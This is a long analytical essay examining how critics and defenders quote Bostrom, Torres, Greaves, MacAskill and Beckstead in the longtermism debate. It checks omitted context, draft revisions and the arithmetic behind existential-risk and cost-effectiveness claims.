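One of Balwit's examples comes from *The Future of Humanity*, an essay that Bostrom wrote in about 2007. In a section on extinction, he explains how an existential catastrophe differs from other disasters. An all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States, or a pandemic that killed 95 per cent of the world's population, might wreck civilisation, but the survivors could recover. Bostrom writes that, from the perspective of humanity as a whole, such a collapse is a potentially recoverable setback, "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for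 mankind", a play on Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon.

In Current Affairs, Torres quoted this line, including the phrase about humanity as a whole, and applied it to climate change. They called it cold comfort for the people of the Maldives, who will lose their homeland, and for the 18 million people in Bangladesh who may be displaced by rising seas and other changes. They concluded that on this view "we shouldn't be too concerned" even if billions died, so long as civilisation survived well enough to fulfil its potential. In the Aeon essay, Torres compared such a disaster to a 90-year-old man having stubbed his toe when he was two.

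Torres left out Bostrom's next sentence in both essays. In that sentence, Bostrom calls an existential catastrophe "qualitatively distinct" from a "mere" collapse of civilisation, but adds that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". Balwit quotes the sentence correctly.

The missing sentence contradicts the claim that we shouldn't be too concerned. It also makes clear that "small misstep" refers to humanity's chances of recovering, not to how much the deaths matter. A reader who saw only the first sentence could easily think Bostrom was indifferent to billions of deaths. The comparison with a stubbed toe, which is Torres's and not Bostrom's, encourages that reading.

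But Bostrom does not say that the two disasters are equally bad. Two outcomes can both be unimaginably bad while one is far worse than the other, and he introduces the thought with "perhaps". In a note to the same sentence, he asks how much worse an existential disaster would be than an event that killed 99 per cent of humanity but allowed for recovery. He says the answer "requires a theory of value" and refers readers to the philosopher Derek Parfit and to two of his own papers, including "Astronomical Waste". A reader who follows that reference and accepts total utilitarianism will conclude that extinction is worse by an enormous factor. So the missing sentence refutes Torres's account of Bostrom's attitude to mass death, but it is much weaker evidence against their account of how he ranks the two disasters.

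The quotation is also a poor guide to Bostrom's view of climate change, because he discusses global warming only in the next section of *The Future of Humanity*. There he predicts that other influences on growth will swamp its economic effects. Torres quotes that prediction and fairly includes his remark that the harm would be huge in absolute terms. But Torres omits Bostrom's statement, two sentences earlier, that the forecasts "might well justify a range of mitigation policies". Readers of Torres's essay could reasonably have concluded that Bostrom saw no case for acting on climate change.

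### Torres's rejoinder

Torres replied to Balwit by reprinting her text and answering it paragraph by paragraph. Torres stopped partway through and promised to address the second half later.

Torres argues that the wider context of the massacre line matters more than the sentence that follows it. They say the phrase "unimaginably bad" plays almost no role in Bostrom's philosophy, while the concept of existential risk plays a large one. Torres adds that the philosopher Peter Singer, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, read Bostrom the same way. Bostrom's note about theories of value gives this reading some support. But it is still an interpretation, and readers needed to see the missing sentence to judge it. Torres could have quoted the sentence and then explained why they think it changes so little.

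Torres also answers the complaint about conditions more generally, saying that they are criticising the view Bostrom sets out and not Bostrom himself. This is a normal way to do philosophy, since a doctrine can be wrong even if nobody holds it, but a critic still has to state the doctrine with its conditions. The answer also conflicts with how Torres used Bostrom's words in 2023, which was to show what he or his colleagues really want. Quoting him cannot show that if it does not matter whether he believes what he wrote.

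Torres's arguments about thought experiments are stronger. They point out that people who study existential risk aim to change the world as well as describe it, and that their ideas have reached very powerful people, including Musk. Torres also argues that a theory with a monstrous implication is flawed even if nobody ever has to act on it. If a theory required killing babies, we would not accept it just because there was always some practical reason to spare them.

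Both points are fair, and Brennan's remark about people who act on philosophy supports the first. But they do not show that anybody has acted on the extreme conclusions. When Brennan went through the conduct Torres objects to, most of it was ordinary campaigning, such as raising money and seeking influence in government. The hardest case for Brennan is Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud. Brennan replies that the movement universally condemned the fraud, but that does not settle whether Bankman-Fried's beliefs about doing good played any part in it.

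Torres responds to the complaint that longtermists' views vary by criticizing only the longtermism of Bostrom and of recent work by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill. Torres even says that they would call themselves a different sort of longtermist. Torres is less careful in the Current Affairs essay, writing in a comparison of extreme poverty with the far future that "for longtermists, the answer is obvious", without specifying which longtermists.

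Torres also says they know many people in the movement, some at its leading institutes, who find longtermism atrocious but keep quiet for fear of losing funding. If so, that would explain why so little dissent appears in print. But it would also mean that the published texts don't reliably show what people at those institutes think, which is close to the defenders' argument.

The rejoinder barely addresses the complaint about old texts. Torres calls the "long reflection", the period in which Ord wants humanity to decide its future, one of the silliest ideas they have come across, but does not explain why. The Current Affairs essay contains a better reply. Torres notes there that Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at one in ten from superintelligent machines and one in a thousand from climate change. Even under Ord's gentler definition, AI ranks well above climate change, and Torres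 was objecting to that ranking.

### A position in between

On an intermediate view, the quotations are accurate about some founders and funders but provide little evidence about whether AI is dangerous or about the motives of most people now working on AI safety. Belfield partly shares this view, since he agrees with much of the criticism of Bostrom but still wants governments to reduce existential risk. Other writers have tried to show that the case for AI safety works without longtermism.

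Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the April 2022 post that started the debate over wording, recommends a slogan and also argues that thoughtful people who care only about the next hundred years would rarely act differently from longtermists. He cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052, soon enough to affect most people alive when he wrote.

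Alexander also describes a case where the two views lead to different conclusions. The choice is between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and having a 1 per cent chance of stopping a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only the living would be indifferent, whereas a longtermist would strongly prefer the chance to stop the war because of the later generations who would otherwise never be born. Alexander thinks real choices almost never look like this, and admits that he invented the certain offer to make the two options equal. He adds that philosophers who really are motivated by longtermism should say so.

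MacAskill's long comment under Alexander's post seriously challenges the intermediate view. He doubts that people who care about the near term and people who care about the long term agree on what to do, and thinks any agreement could easily break down. If campaigners persuade the public that AI will be enormously powerful, but not to care about future generations, some people may decide that the benefits to those now alive, perhaps even digital immortality, are worth the risk, and try to speed AI up. Others may lose interest if progress slows. If MacAskill is right, a coalition against dangerous AI may last only while its members' different reasons lead them to support the same actions. That gives a better reason to ask about motives than most of the quotations do.

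The full comment also weakens Gleiberman's inference that leaders choose whatever wording gets results. MacAskill wrote that he gets nervous about any plan that promotes neither the movement's fundamental beliefs nor a weaker version of them. He preferred to talk about longtermism because it was closer to his own view, though he wasn't sure it was better publicity. Critics can still object to the weaker version of longtermism, which he promotes partly because he is more confident it is true, and partly because it "gets almost all the value" of the strong version, which usually recommends the same actions in practice.

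Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, argues in the interview *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021) that preventing existential catastrophes passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even if the long-term future counts for nothing. Shulman and Thornley (2024) develop this argument in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, and accept one of the critics' main points. They say that a prominent longtermist argument "overshoots" because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this demands extreme sacrifices from people now alive, so a democratic government cannot base its policy on it. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

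Ord disagrees with them about the overshoot, replying that on many moral views, it would be especially bad for one generation to wipe out humanity for good, and worth much extra effort to prevent. Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists make cost-benefit analysis their political goal, because they think voters could accept it and it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. They published this advice openly, though a suspicious reader might see it as a way to get nearly the same result with a more popular argument.

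These writers are insiders. Shulman was also a research associate at Bostrom's institute, and Elliott Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Thorstad, the critic who co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, attacks the founding argument on its own terms. He argues that, contrary to what most people expect, those who believe existential risk is high should place less value on reducing it.

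Suppose, for example, that the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century. A civilisation that gets through this century can expect to last about five centuries, counting this one, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 centuries, or about five years. If the risk were only 1 per cent in every century, the same cut would gain 0.01 × 100 = 1 century. To keep the astronomical figures, longtermists have to assume that the danger is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing. Bostrom describes this possibility in *The Future of Humanity*, where he suggests that superintelligent planning and settlements in space might make civilisation very long-lived. Thorstad considers the assumption questionable.

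His argument does not prove the intermediate view, because it does not address why people work on AI safety. But it shows that a critic can accept that the founders meant what they said and reject their reasoning about the far future without changing the danger to people alive today, since someone can want to avoid being killed by AI in the next 30 years without assuming that civilisation will last another million.

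## Two philosophy papers: "Astronomical Waste" and "The Case for Strong Longtermism"

Most of the dispute about Bostrom's seven-page paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) concerns one sentence. Bostrom asks whether people who want the greatest total happiness should develop technology faster or make it safer.

### How Bostrom reached his numbers

Bostrom begins by arguing that waiting wastes the energy of stars, which an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. To estimate how many, he calculates how many human minds could run as computer simulations powered by the stars of the Virgo supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own.

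1. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
2. With very advanced technology, the energy of one star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second, which makes 10⁵⁵ for all the stars.
3. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second.
4. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ minds running at the same time. If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives.

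A century lasts about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. The rounding doesn't affect his point, which is only that the numbers are huge.

Bostrom adds a biological estimate for readers who don't want to assume that a computer can host a person. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and more than ten trillion (10¹³) potential lives would be lost with each second of delay. He also mentions another author's figure of 10⁴⁶ lives per century but doesn't rely on it, because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the wasted energy.

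These sums describe what physics might permit. They don't estimate how likely people are to settle the supercluster or when they might do so.

### Why a little safety outweighs a long delay

Bostrom admits that the argument so far looks like a case for developing technology as fast as possible. He then points out that a civilisation might never reach the stars. Because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone today could cause or prevent last for years or decades, losing the whole future is far worse than starting it late.

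Suppose a settled civilisation would last a billion years, each equally valuable. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of that future, as much as would be gained by raising the chance of having it by one percentage point. A total utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of up to 10 million years in exchange for one percentage point less risk. Bostrom writes "over 10 million years", which allows for a future longer than a billion years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk by more than one part in a billion.

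A total utilitarian who ran an AI company and followed Bostrom's reasoning in "Astronomical Waste" would slow down whenever doing so made the outcome even slightly safer. That makes the paper an odd favourite for Elon Musk or anyone else who wants to build AI quickly.

### The condition that critics leave out

Bostrom's famous line about priorities "one, two, three and four" comes straight after the calculation about delay, and the word "consequently" links the two. Defenders are right that without its opening words, "For standard utilitarians", the line reads like a personal recommendation.

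Restoring the omitted words helps the defenders less than they suggest, though, because Bostrom writes a page earlier that utilitarians "are not the only ones who should strongly oppose astronomical waste". He argues that someone who values friendship, noble character and beauty as well as happiness should agree, provided they don't give a person's welfare less weight because many other happy people exist or because that welfare comes later. He adds that even these conditions can be loosened to some extent.

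Bostrom thinks people with many different moral views should regard the empty universe as an enormous loss, but he addresses his ranking of priorities only to utilitarians. A person can agree that the loss is enormous and still believe that she owes more to her children, or that she must keep her promises regardless. In his final paragraph, Bostrom says that views that combine utilitarianism with other principles "might or might not" reach the same conclusions. A critic could therefore fairly write that Bostrom expects many non-utilitarians to share his alarm, but not that he tells everyone to put existential risk first.

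Bostrom says that his conclusion survives "some degree" of discounting, but it survives only a tiny degree. Discounting here means counting future welfare for less the later it comes. At 1 per cent a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of a life today, so 10³⁸ such lives would together count for a few millionths of one present life. Even 10,000 years is much too soon, because light takes about 100 million years to cross the supercluster. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, but readers who accept even a little of it can ignore Bostrom's figures.

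### What follows for people already alive

Critics seldom quote the fourth and last part of "Astronomical Waste", where Bostrom drops the assumption that extra lives make the world better. He asks what a person-affecting utilitarian should do, and his answer depends on whether anyone alive now will live long enough to benefit from space settlement.

If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space colonization, extinction would deprive them only of their remaining ordinary years, about 40 on average. Bostrom places this loss "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. In that case he offers no general rule about where to focus, because the answer depends on each person's skills and opportunities. One person might do more good by fighting malaria and another by preventing nuclear war.

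Bostrom then argues that some people alive today might live to see the cosmic future. Machines might become far more capable within our lifetimes, or medicine might stop ageing. Technological forecasts have a poor record, so he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 per cent. He also thinks vast resources might do people a lot of good. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, but future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why those should stop being valuable.

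A 1 per cent chance of living for a billion years has an expected value of 10 million years, far more than the 40 years of ordinary life. On these assumptions, a person-affecting utilitarian has a far stronger reason to prevent extinction. She also has a new reason to hurry, because she gains nothing from a future that arrives after her death. She therefore cannot always put safety first, the way a total utilitarian would.

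A rough calculation with current figures shows how far the two kinds of utilitarian can differ. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the eight billion alive. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end ageing and disease as soon as it arrived. A person-affecting utilitarian would then accept a one-year delay only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points, whereas a total utilitarian would accept it for a reduction of one part in a billion. If superintelligence did nothing about ageing, however, people now alive would lose much less by waiting, and the person-affecting utilitarian would also accept a delay for a small gain in safety.

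Defenders should be careful about citing this part of the paper to show that Bostrom cares about living people. It does argue for preventing extinction without relying on the trillions of people who might be born later. But in the modest version of that argument, existential risk still competes with poverty as a priority. The stronger version depends on some people alive today living for an extraordinarily long time, which is an unusual concern.

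Bostrom returned to the question in a 2026 working paper on the best time to build superintelligence from the standpoint of people who already exist. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In many of his models, building it is worth a high chance of catastrophe, and the best plan is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. This is nearly the opposite of what the 2003 paper recommends to total utilitarians, though it follows naturally from that paper's last few pages.

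### What Bostrom himself believes

Neither paper settles which moral view Bostrom holds, because in both he works out what follows from a view without saying that he holds it. The opening of the 2003 paper is less neutral. Before naming any moral theory, Bostrom describes suns heating "empty rooms" and laments the decay of "our great common endowment". It is hard to call unused starlight waste without thinking that someone ought to use it.

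Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks is better evidence of his own outlook. He wrote there that wars, plagues and other past disasters were tragic for the people they struck but "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. His reason was that none of them had much changed the total amount of human happiness and suffering or decided the long-term fate of the species. This is very close to how a total utilitarian would judge them, though he did not present it as a view only utilitarians would hold. But in the same paper he proposed avoiding existential disaster only as a rule of thumb, because people have other moral aims too.

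Bostrom returned to this arithmetic in a 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority, in a passage that Greaves and MacAskill quote. On his most conservative estimate, an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). He adds that "one might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. That conclusion requires one of his larger estimates, since a hundred million is less than a billion. His wording also leaves it unclear whether he accepts the conclusion or is only reporting what the estimates imply.

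Bostrom's defenders say he is not a consequentialist, meaning he does not judge actions only by their results. Some of his writing fits that description. In 2009 he published a dialogue about Pascal's mugging, in which the mugger talks a philosopher out of his wallet. Someone who thought expected value always gave the right answer would have little reason to find the story troubling. In a note to "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom also mentions that utilitarians may have to compromise if our actions can affect infinitely many people, a problem he sets aside.

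Critics can show that Bostrom thinks losing the far future would be vastly worse than any disaster humanity has survived, a belief he has held publicly for more than 20 years. But these papers don't establish that he wants people to neglect everything else to protect that future.

### The advice to ignore a thousand years

Greaves and MacAskill argued, as Bostrom had not, that the far future should guide almost everybody's most important choices. They released the first version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism" in September 2019, labelled "Work in Progress". One passage in it is even easier to attack than Bostrom's four priorities. They wrote that when we evaluate actions, "we can in the first instance often simply ignore" all the effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

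The advice makes more sense given their 2019 thesis that, in a wide class of decisions, the best option is among a fairly small group with the best effects on the very long run. If a donor has a hundred possible projects and five have outstanding long-run effects, the thesis implies that the best project overall is one of those five. The donor can identify the five without considering the next thousand years, then use nearer effects to choose among them. But if the thesis is false, the donor may rule out the best project at the start.

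Vaden Masrani (2020), in his blog post *Against longtermism* (not Torres's essay of the same name), quoted the passage at length and mentioned that the paper was still a draft, but his paraphrase was much less careful. He said strong longtermism lets us completely ignore the consequences of our actions for a thousand years, and gives anyone who doesn't think they are adding to existential risk "carte blanche permission to treat others however one pleases". He added that because there will always be another thousand years ahead, people could go on treating each other badly forever.

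The paraphrase omits the words "often" and "in the first instance", and it presents a method for drawing up a shortlist as a claim that suffering doesn't matter. It also omits Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that none of the options under consideration would do significant net harm in the short term. Given that assumption, their argument doesn't justify choosing an option that would.

But Greaves and MacAskill's account of duty gave Masrani some reason to worry. They argued that when the stakes are very high, moral constraints and personal freedoms "tend to be outweighed", and people should simply do whatever is best. Philosophers usually count rules against lying, stealing and killing among such constraints. Greaves and MacAskill had milder examples in mind, such as changing careers or living more frugally, but their general principle was not limited to those cases.

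### What they changed in 2021

The June 2021 version differs from the draft in several ways.

| | September 2019 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | "A wide class" | "The most important" ones facing people today |
| When the far future begins | Perhaps 100 or even 1,000 years from now | Perhaps 100 years from now |
| Near-term effects | Often safe to ignore at first; little more than tie-breakers | Looking only at far-future effects is a way to find the near-best options |
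| Expected number of future people | At least 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴, with lower figures of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for cautious readers |
| Duty when the stakes are very high | Constraints and personal freedoms tend to give way | Choose a near-best option if no serious constraint is involved and the sacrifice is fairly minor |

The later version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism" drops the words "simply ignore" and the references to a thousand years and tie-breakers. Greaves and MacAskill still write that, where their thesis holds, one can identify the near-best options by focusing "in the first instance only on far-future effects". A critic who quotes the old sentence is therefore quoting a discarded draft, but Greaves and MacAskill haven't abandoned the method it describes.

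Between 2019 and 2021, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" narrowed the range of decisions its thesis about value covers but made the thesis more demanding. The 2019 version said the thesis probably applied well beyond philanthropists who are free to choose any cause. Its example was Sophie, a grant-maker comparing programmes that treat children for intestinal worms in two countries. One programme treats more children per dollar, but the other operates in a faster-growing economy, so the benefits to its children's later incomes compound more quickly. Looking further ahead could therefore reverse her choice. The 2021 version drops this example and bases the thesis on three decisions: how a society spends unrestricted money, how an individual spends it, and which career a person chooses. It says far-future effects may also matter most in decisions such as whether to have a child, but calls this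 "far from obvious". It also adds the claim that every near-best option in the important cases does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The most significant revision concerns duty. "The Case for Strong Longtermism" no longer claims that high stakes outweigh constraints in general, and its new argument covers only decisions in which no serious constraint stands in the way. In a note, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether good long-run consequences could have justified the guillotine in the French Revolution. They think not, because rules against such serious wrongs are close to absolute, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term benefit. This answers Masrani's accusation better than anything in the draft passage he quotes.

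The paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, a 2025 collection by Greaves and colleagues, and the authors still defend strong longtermism there about both value and duty. In another chapter, "Minimal and Expansive Longtermism", Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments support only a minimal longtermism. In their view, those arguments don't establish that there are many ways to improve the far future, that these determine the value of our options in nearly every decision, or that they would continue to do so for decades even after heavy investment. Greaves and Tarsney leave open whether that more expansive view is true. Since Greaves also co-wrote the original paper, a critic who says that longtermists want the far future to govern every choice is attributing to her a claim that she regards as unproven.

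### The price of a life

Greaves and MacAskill put figures on AI safety work in both versions. In the 2019 version, they imagined Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 who wants to do as much good as she can. They supposed that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001 per cent, and that smaller sums would have proportionate effects. Shivani's $10,000 would then lower it by one part in ten billion. With 10¹⁵ people expected to come, her gift would do as much good as saving 100,000 lives. The same sum spent on bed nets that protect people from malaria would save about three lives, at $3,500 per life.

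In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill explained where the 0.001 per cent came from. They assumed at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century, and guessed that $1 billion would remove at least 1 per cent of that risk. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.001 per cent. They made similar estimates for finding asteroids and strengthening health systems against pandemics, and compared the results with bed nets, which by then cost about $4,000 per life saved.

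| What $100 buys, in lives saved or the equivalent | If 10²⁴ people are expected | If 10¹⁸ are expected | If 10¹⁴ are expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

All three kinds of long-term work beat bed nets when the expected future population is large. If it is only 10¹⁴ people, an estimate that leaves out space settlement and digital minds, only AI safety still does. The argument therefore depends on AI safety for readers who find the space-faring scenarios too speculative.

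The AI estimate also has the weakest evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but nobody has measured how much $1 billion would reduce the risk from AI. Masrani's best objection is that the figure for malaria comes from careful measurement while the figures for long-term work are made up, and that putting both into the same formula hides how little anyone knows about the long-term work. Greaves and MacAskill partly agree. They list the cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest points in their case, and they show that a sufficiently pessimistic reader would reach a different answer. With 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001 per cent risk from AI, and $1 billion removing only 0.001 per cent of that risk, $100 would save 0.001 lives, far fewer than if it were spent on bed nets. They consider that combination of assumptions unreasonable but accept that others may dispute this.

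The same figures can also show how much the argument depends on the far future. Suppose that only the eight billion people alive today count, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all of them. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, it saves 80,000 lives on average, or one for every $12,500. That is about three times the cost of saving a life with bed nets, so Shivani should fund the nets, though it is far less than the millions of dollars that rich governments often spend for each life they save through safety rules. But if the risk is 5 per cent, the median answer in the surveys that Greaves and MacAskill cite, instead of 0.1 per cent, and the money reduces it by the same proportion, the cost falls to $250 per life. AI safety then saves lives for less than bed nets do, even if future people don't count.

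All of this depends on Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what $1 billion can prevent, and on how neglected the work was in 2021. They say that neglect is crucial to their argument, because the first money spent on a problem usually achieves the most. If their guess is anywhere near right, spending on AI safety is worthwhile even without counting the far future, though counting it makes the estimated benefit many orders of magnitude larger.

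The AI scenarios in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" are surprisingly different from the usual public warning that AI might kill everyone. In them, a superintelligence takes control, either for itself or for a dictator, and civilisation carries on under it with a huge population that may consist mostly of conscious machines. Greaves and MacAskill value AI safety because it could make those lives go better. Since a large population will exist either way, they say the argument survives on many person-affecting views. Someone who wants to slow AI down because she does not want her family to die can share their conclusion without using any of this reasoning.

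### Small chances and real people

Greaves and MacAskill want to persuade non-utilitarians, many of whom object to adding up tiny benefits. In an example from the 2019 version, they compare saving Alice for certain with holding a lottery that will save one of a million other people. Either choice saves one person, but each of the million has only a one-in-a-million chance of being saved, and some philosophers think we should save Alice because her claim is much stronger.

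Far-future projects resemble the lottery because they give each possible future person a tiny chance of a great benefit. "The Case for Strong Longtermism" points out that bed nets also resemble it, since most of the people who receive one would never have died of malaria. Cash grants to named families don't, so someone who sides with Alice might prefer them to both bed nets and far-future projects.

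The 2019 version treats this as an objection about duty, not value. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill reply that the objection proves too much. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would make almost no difference to any particular stranger, yet he might still have had a duty to fight. The same goes for voting or cutting one's carbon emissions. They concede in a note that none of these examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, which may be what matters. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, disputes their claim that strong longtermism fits plausible moral views of this kind. Like hostile journalists, he relies on the 2019 version, which Greaves and MacAskill had revised a year before his paper.

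A related worry is what philosophers call fanaticism, the willingness to give up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Greaves and MacAskill ask readers to choose between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die.

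"The Case for Strong Longtermism" calls its reliance on tiny probabilities one of the most plausible ways in which its argument might fail. Its main reply is that the probabilities are not so tiny for a society as a whole. Spending $1 billion on AI safety might have a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, and people wear cycle helmets to guard against less likely harms. A single donor who gives $10,000 has perhaps a one-in-ten-billion chance, and the paper admits that the case is less clear here. The best-known paper on strong longtermism therefore leaves open whether its reasoning should persuade an individual donor, though many summaries by critics present it as having no doubts.

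### MacAskill's choice of definition

In July 2019, about two months before the working paper, MacAskill proposed in an EA Forum post that "longtermism" should mean the milder idea that making the long-run future go well is important and that society neglects it. He defined strong longtermism separately, as the view that long-run effects are the main reason some of our actions are better than others.

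Some of his reasons were about publicity. He thought the milder idea would appeal to much of the public, including policymakers and business leaders, while the stronger one would meet a lot of resistance. He also thought longtermists would get most of what they wanted if people came to see the long-run future as one important priority. He observed that environmentalists and feminists say their causes matter without claiming that nothing ever matters more.

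Torres is therefore right that public appeal influenced MacAskill's choice. But MacAskill wasn't hiding the stronger view, since he defined it in the same post. Greaves and MacAskill are just as open in the working paper. They introduce longtermism on the first page, say that they "accept this view but go further", and defend the strong version in the rest of the paper. Still, a minister who reads neither document and hears only the milder view would not learn about the stronger one.

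## The dissertation passage on saving lives in rich and poor countries

Most of the calculations in "Astronomical Waste" and "The Case for Strong Longtermism" concern people who may never exist. Beckstead (2013) compared people alive today in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a philosophy dissertation he submitted to Rutgers University in May 2013. He wrote that it now seemed to him substantially more important to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one. The comparison takes up five sentences on page 11 of the dissertation, which is about 200 pages long.

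### What the dissertation argues

Beckstead's main thesis is that, from a global perspective, what matters most is doing what is best for the general path our descendants take "over the coming millions, billions, and trillions of years". He means best in expectation, which is an average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely it is. His argument has five steps:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
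2. If it may, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things humanity could do would change the path of its descendants by an amount that isn't ridiculously small.
4. If the second and third points are right, what matters most from a global perspective is doing what is best for that path.
5. So that is what matters most.

In the third step, even a change that makes the future one millionth better counts. In a later calculation, Beckstead supposes that civilisation's expected lifespan is ten billion years. A millionth of that is 10,000 years, about twice as long as people have been writing.

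The second step depends on ethics as much as on astronomy. Beckstead divides history into long periods and assumes that a period full of good lives is better than an empty one. He also assumes that a good period counts the same regardless of when it comes or what happens in the others, and that a gamble is worth its average result. He can then add the periods up, so a future that lasts a thousand times longer at the same quality is about a thousand times better. But he admits that the simplest assumptions supporting his thesis also imply that even a tiny chance of an infinitely good outcome beats a guaranteed finite one. He says he has no solution to this paradox.

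On page 3, he also calls the arguments of the thesis as a whole highly speculative and says he doesn't have "great confidence" in their conclusion. He still thinks that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people take it less seriously than they should.

### The paragraph on page 11

The passage depends on what Beckstead calls ripple effects. If someone cures a child's blindness, the child has a better life, but the parents also gain free time and the child may grow up to be a more productive worker. Those benefits reach other people, who affect others in turn, and economic growth may compound them for centuries. Beckstead thinks these indirect effects could far exceed the direct benefit to the child.

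Beckstead brings up rich and poor countries in a section on why his question matters in practice. Some ways of shaping the far future are narrow, such as stopping an asteroid, and others are broad, such as improving education for talented young people. He argues that if the broad ones are best, we need to find out which causes have the largest ripple effects. He says the answers may be surprising and gives two examples.

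His first example, which critics seldom quote, is reducing suffering on factory farms. He writes that this would be extremely important by any ordinary standard that takes animals seriously. But he believes it does very little to shape the far future, so he now considers it much less important, compared with other things, than he used to.

He suggests that saving a life in a poor country may have considerably smaller ripple effects than saving one in a rich country, because rich countries innovate substantially more and their workers are much more productive. By ordinary humanitarian standards, or at least enlightened ones, saving a life is about equally important in either place, provided that the lives improve by similar amounts. But it now seems "more plausible" to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important", "other things being equal".

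In the example about animals, Beckstead had started asking how much an action changes everything that comes later, as well as how much it helps the creature it is meant to help. He hadn't decided that pigs feel less pain than he once thought. On page 71 he applies the same test to people within a country, saying that some "are not productive members of society" and that helping them may have limited ripple effects. He adds that it is often hard to tell in advance who these people will be, so helping people in general still tends to make society more productive. The test doesn't consider race or nationality as such, but it makes the importance of saving people depend partly on how useful they will be to others, which many readers will find ugly wherever he applies it.

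In the dissertation, Beckstead uses "important" and "better" to refer only to good and bad consequences for the world. On page 9 he sets aside justice, special obligations and how much people today should sacrifice for later generations, saying that he has no quick answers. The passage therefore doesn't establish what a doctor, a government or a donor should do.

On the page before the passage, Beckstead also writes that "no one knows" how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach, or how positive they are. This undermines the example more than he acknowledges. In his third chapter he tries to estimate the effect of slightly faster development. He supposes that over the next 100 years there is a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1 per cent chance that this kills everyone. If humanity got through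 the period in 99 years instead, the risk of war might fall by a hundredth. The chance of extinction would then drop by one in 100 million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸), which is worth 100 years of civilisation if ten billion years are at stake. But he accepts that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years.

He gives only two reasons for thinking that lives saved in rich countries have larger ripple effects, innovation and productivity, and both also speed up development. If faster development makes a catastrophe more likely, the larger effects of saving a life in a rich country could be mostly bad. His list of threats includes dangerous future technologies, which rich countries are most likely to invent.

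A country's productivity today is also a poor guide to its importance over millions of years. Suppose workers in a rich country produce 50 times as much as workers in a poor one, but output per worker grows by 2 per cent a year in the rich country and 5 per cent in the poor one. The poor country would catch up in about 135 years. Few countries could sustain such a lead in growth for that long, but 135 years is almost nothing on the timescale Beckstead has in mind.

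*Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview from July 2013, suggests another way the example might fail. In it, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined that curing iodine deficiency in India might produce thousands of extra world-class thinkers two generations later. He thought this unlikely and meant it only as an illustration, but it shows that someone could accept everything Beckstead says about the far future and still conclude that the best place to help people is a poor country.

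### What "other things being equal" leaves out

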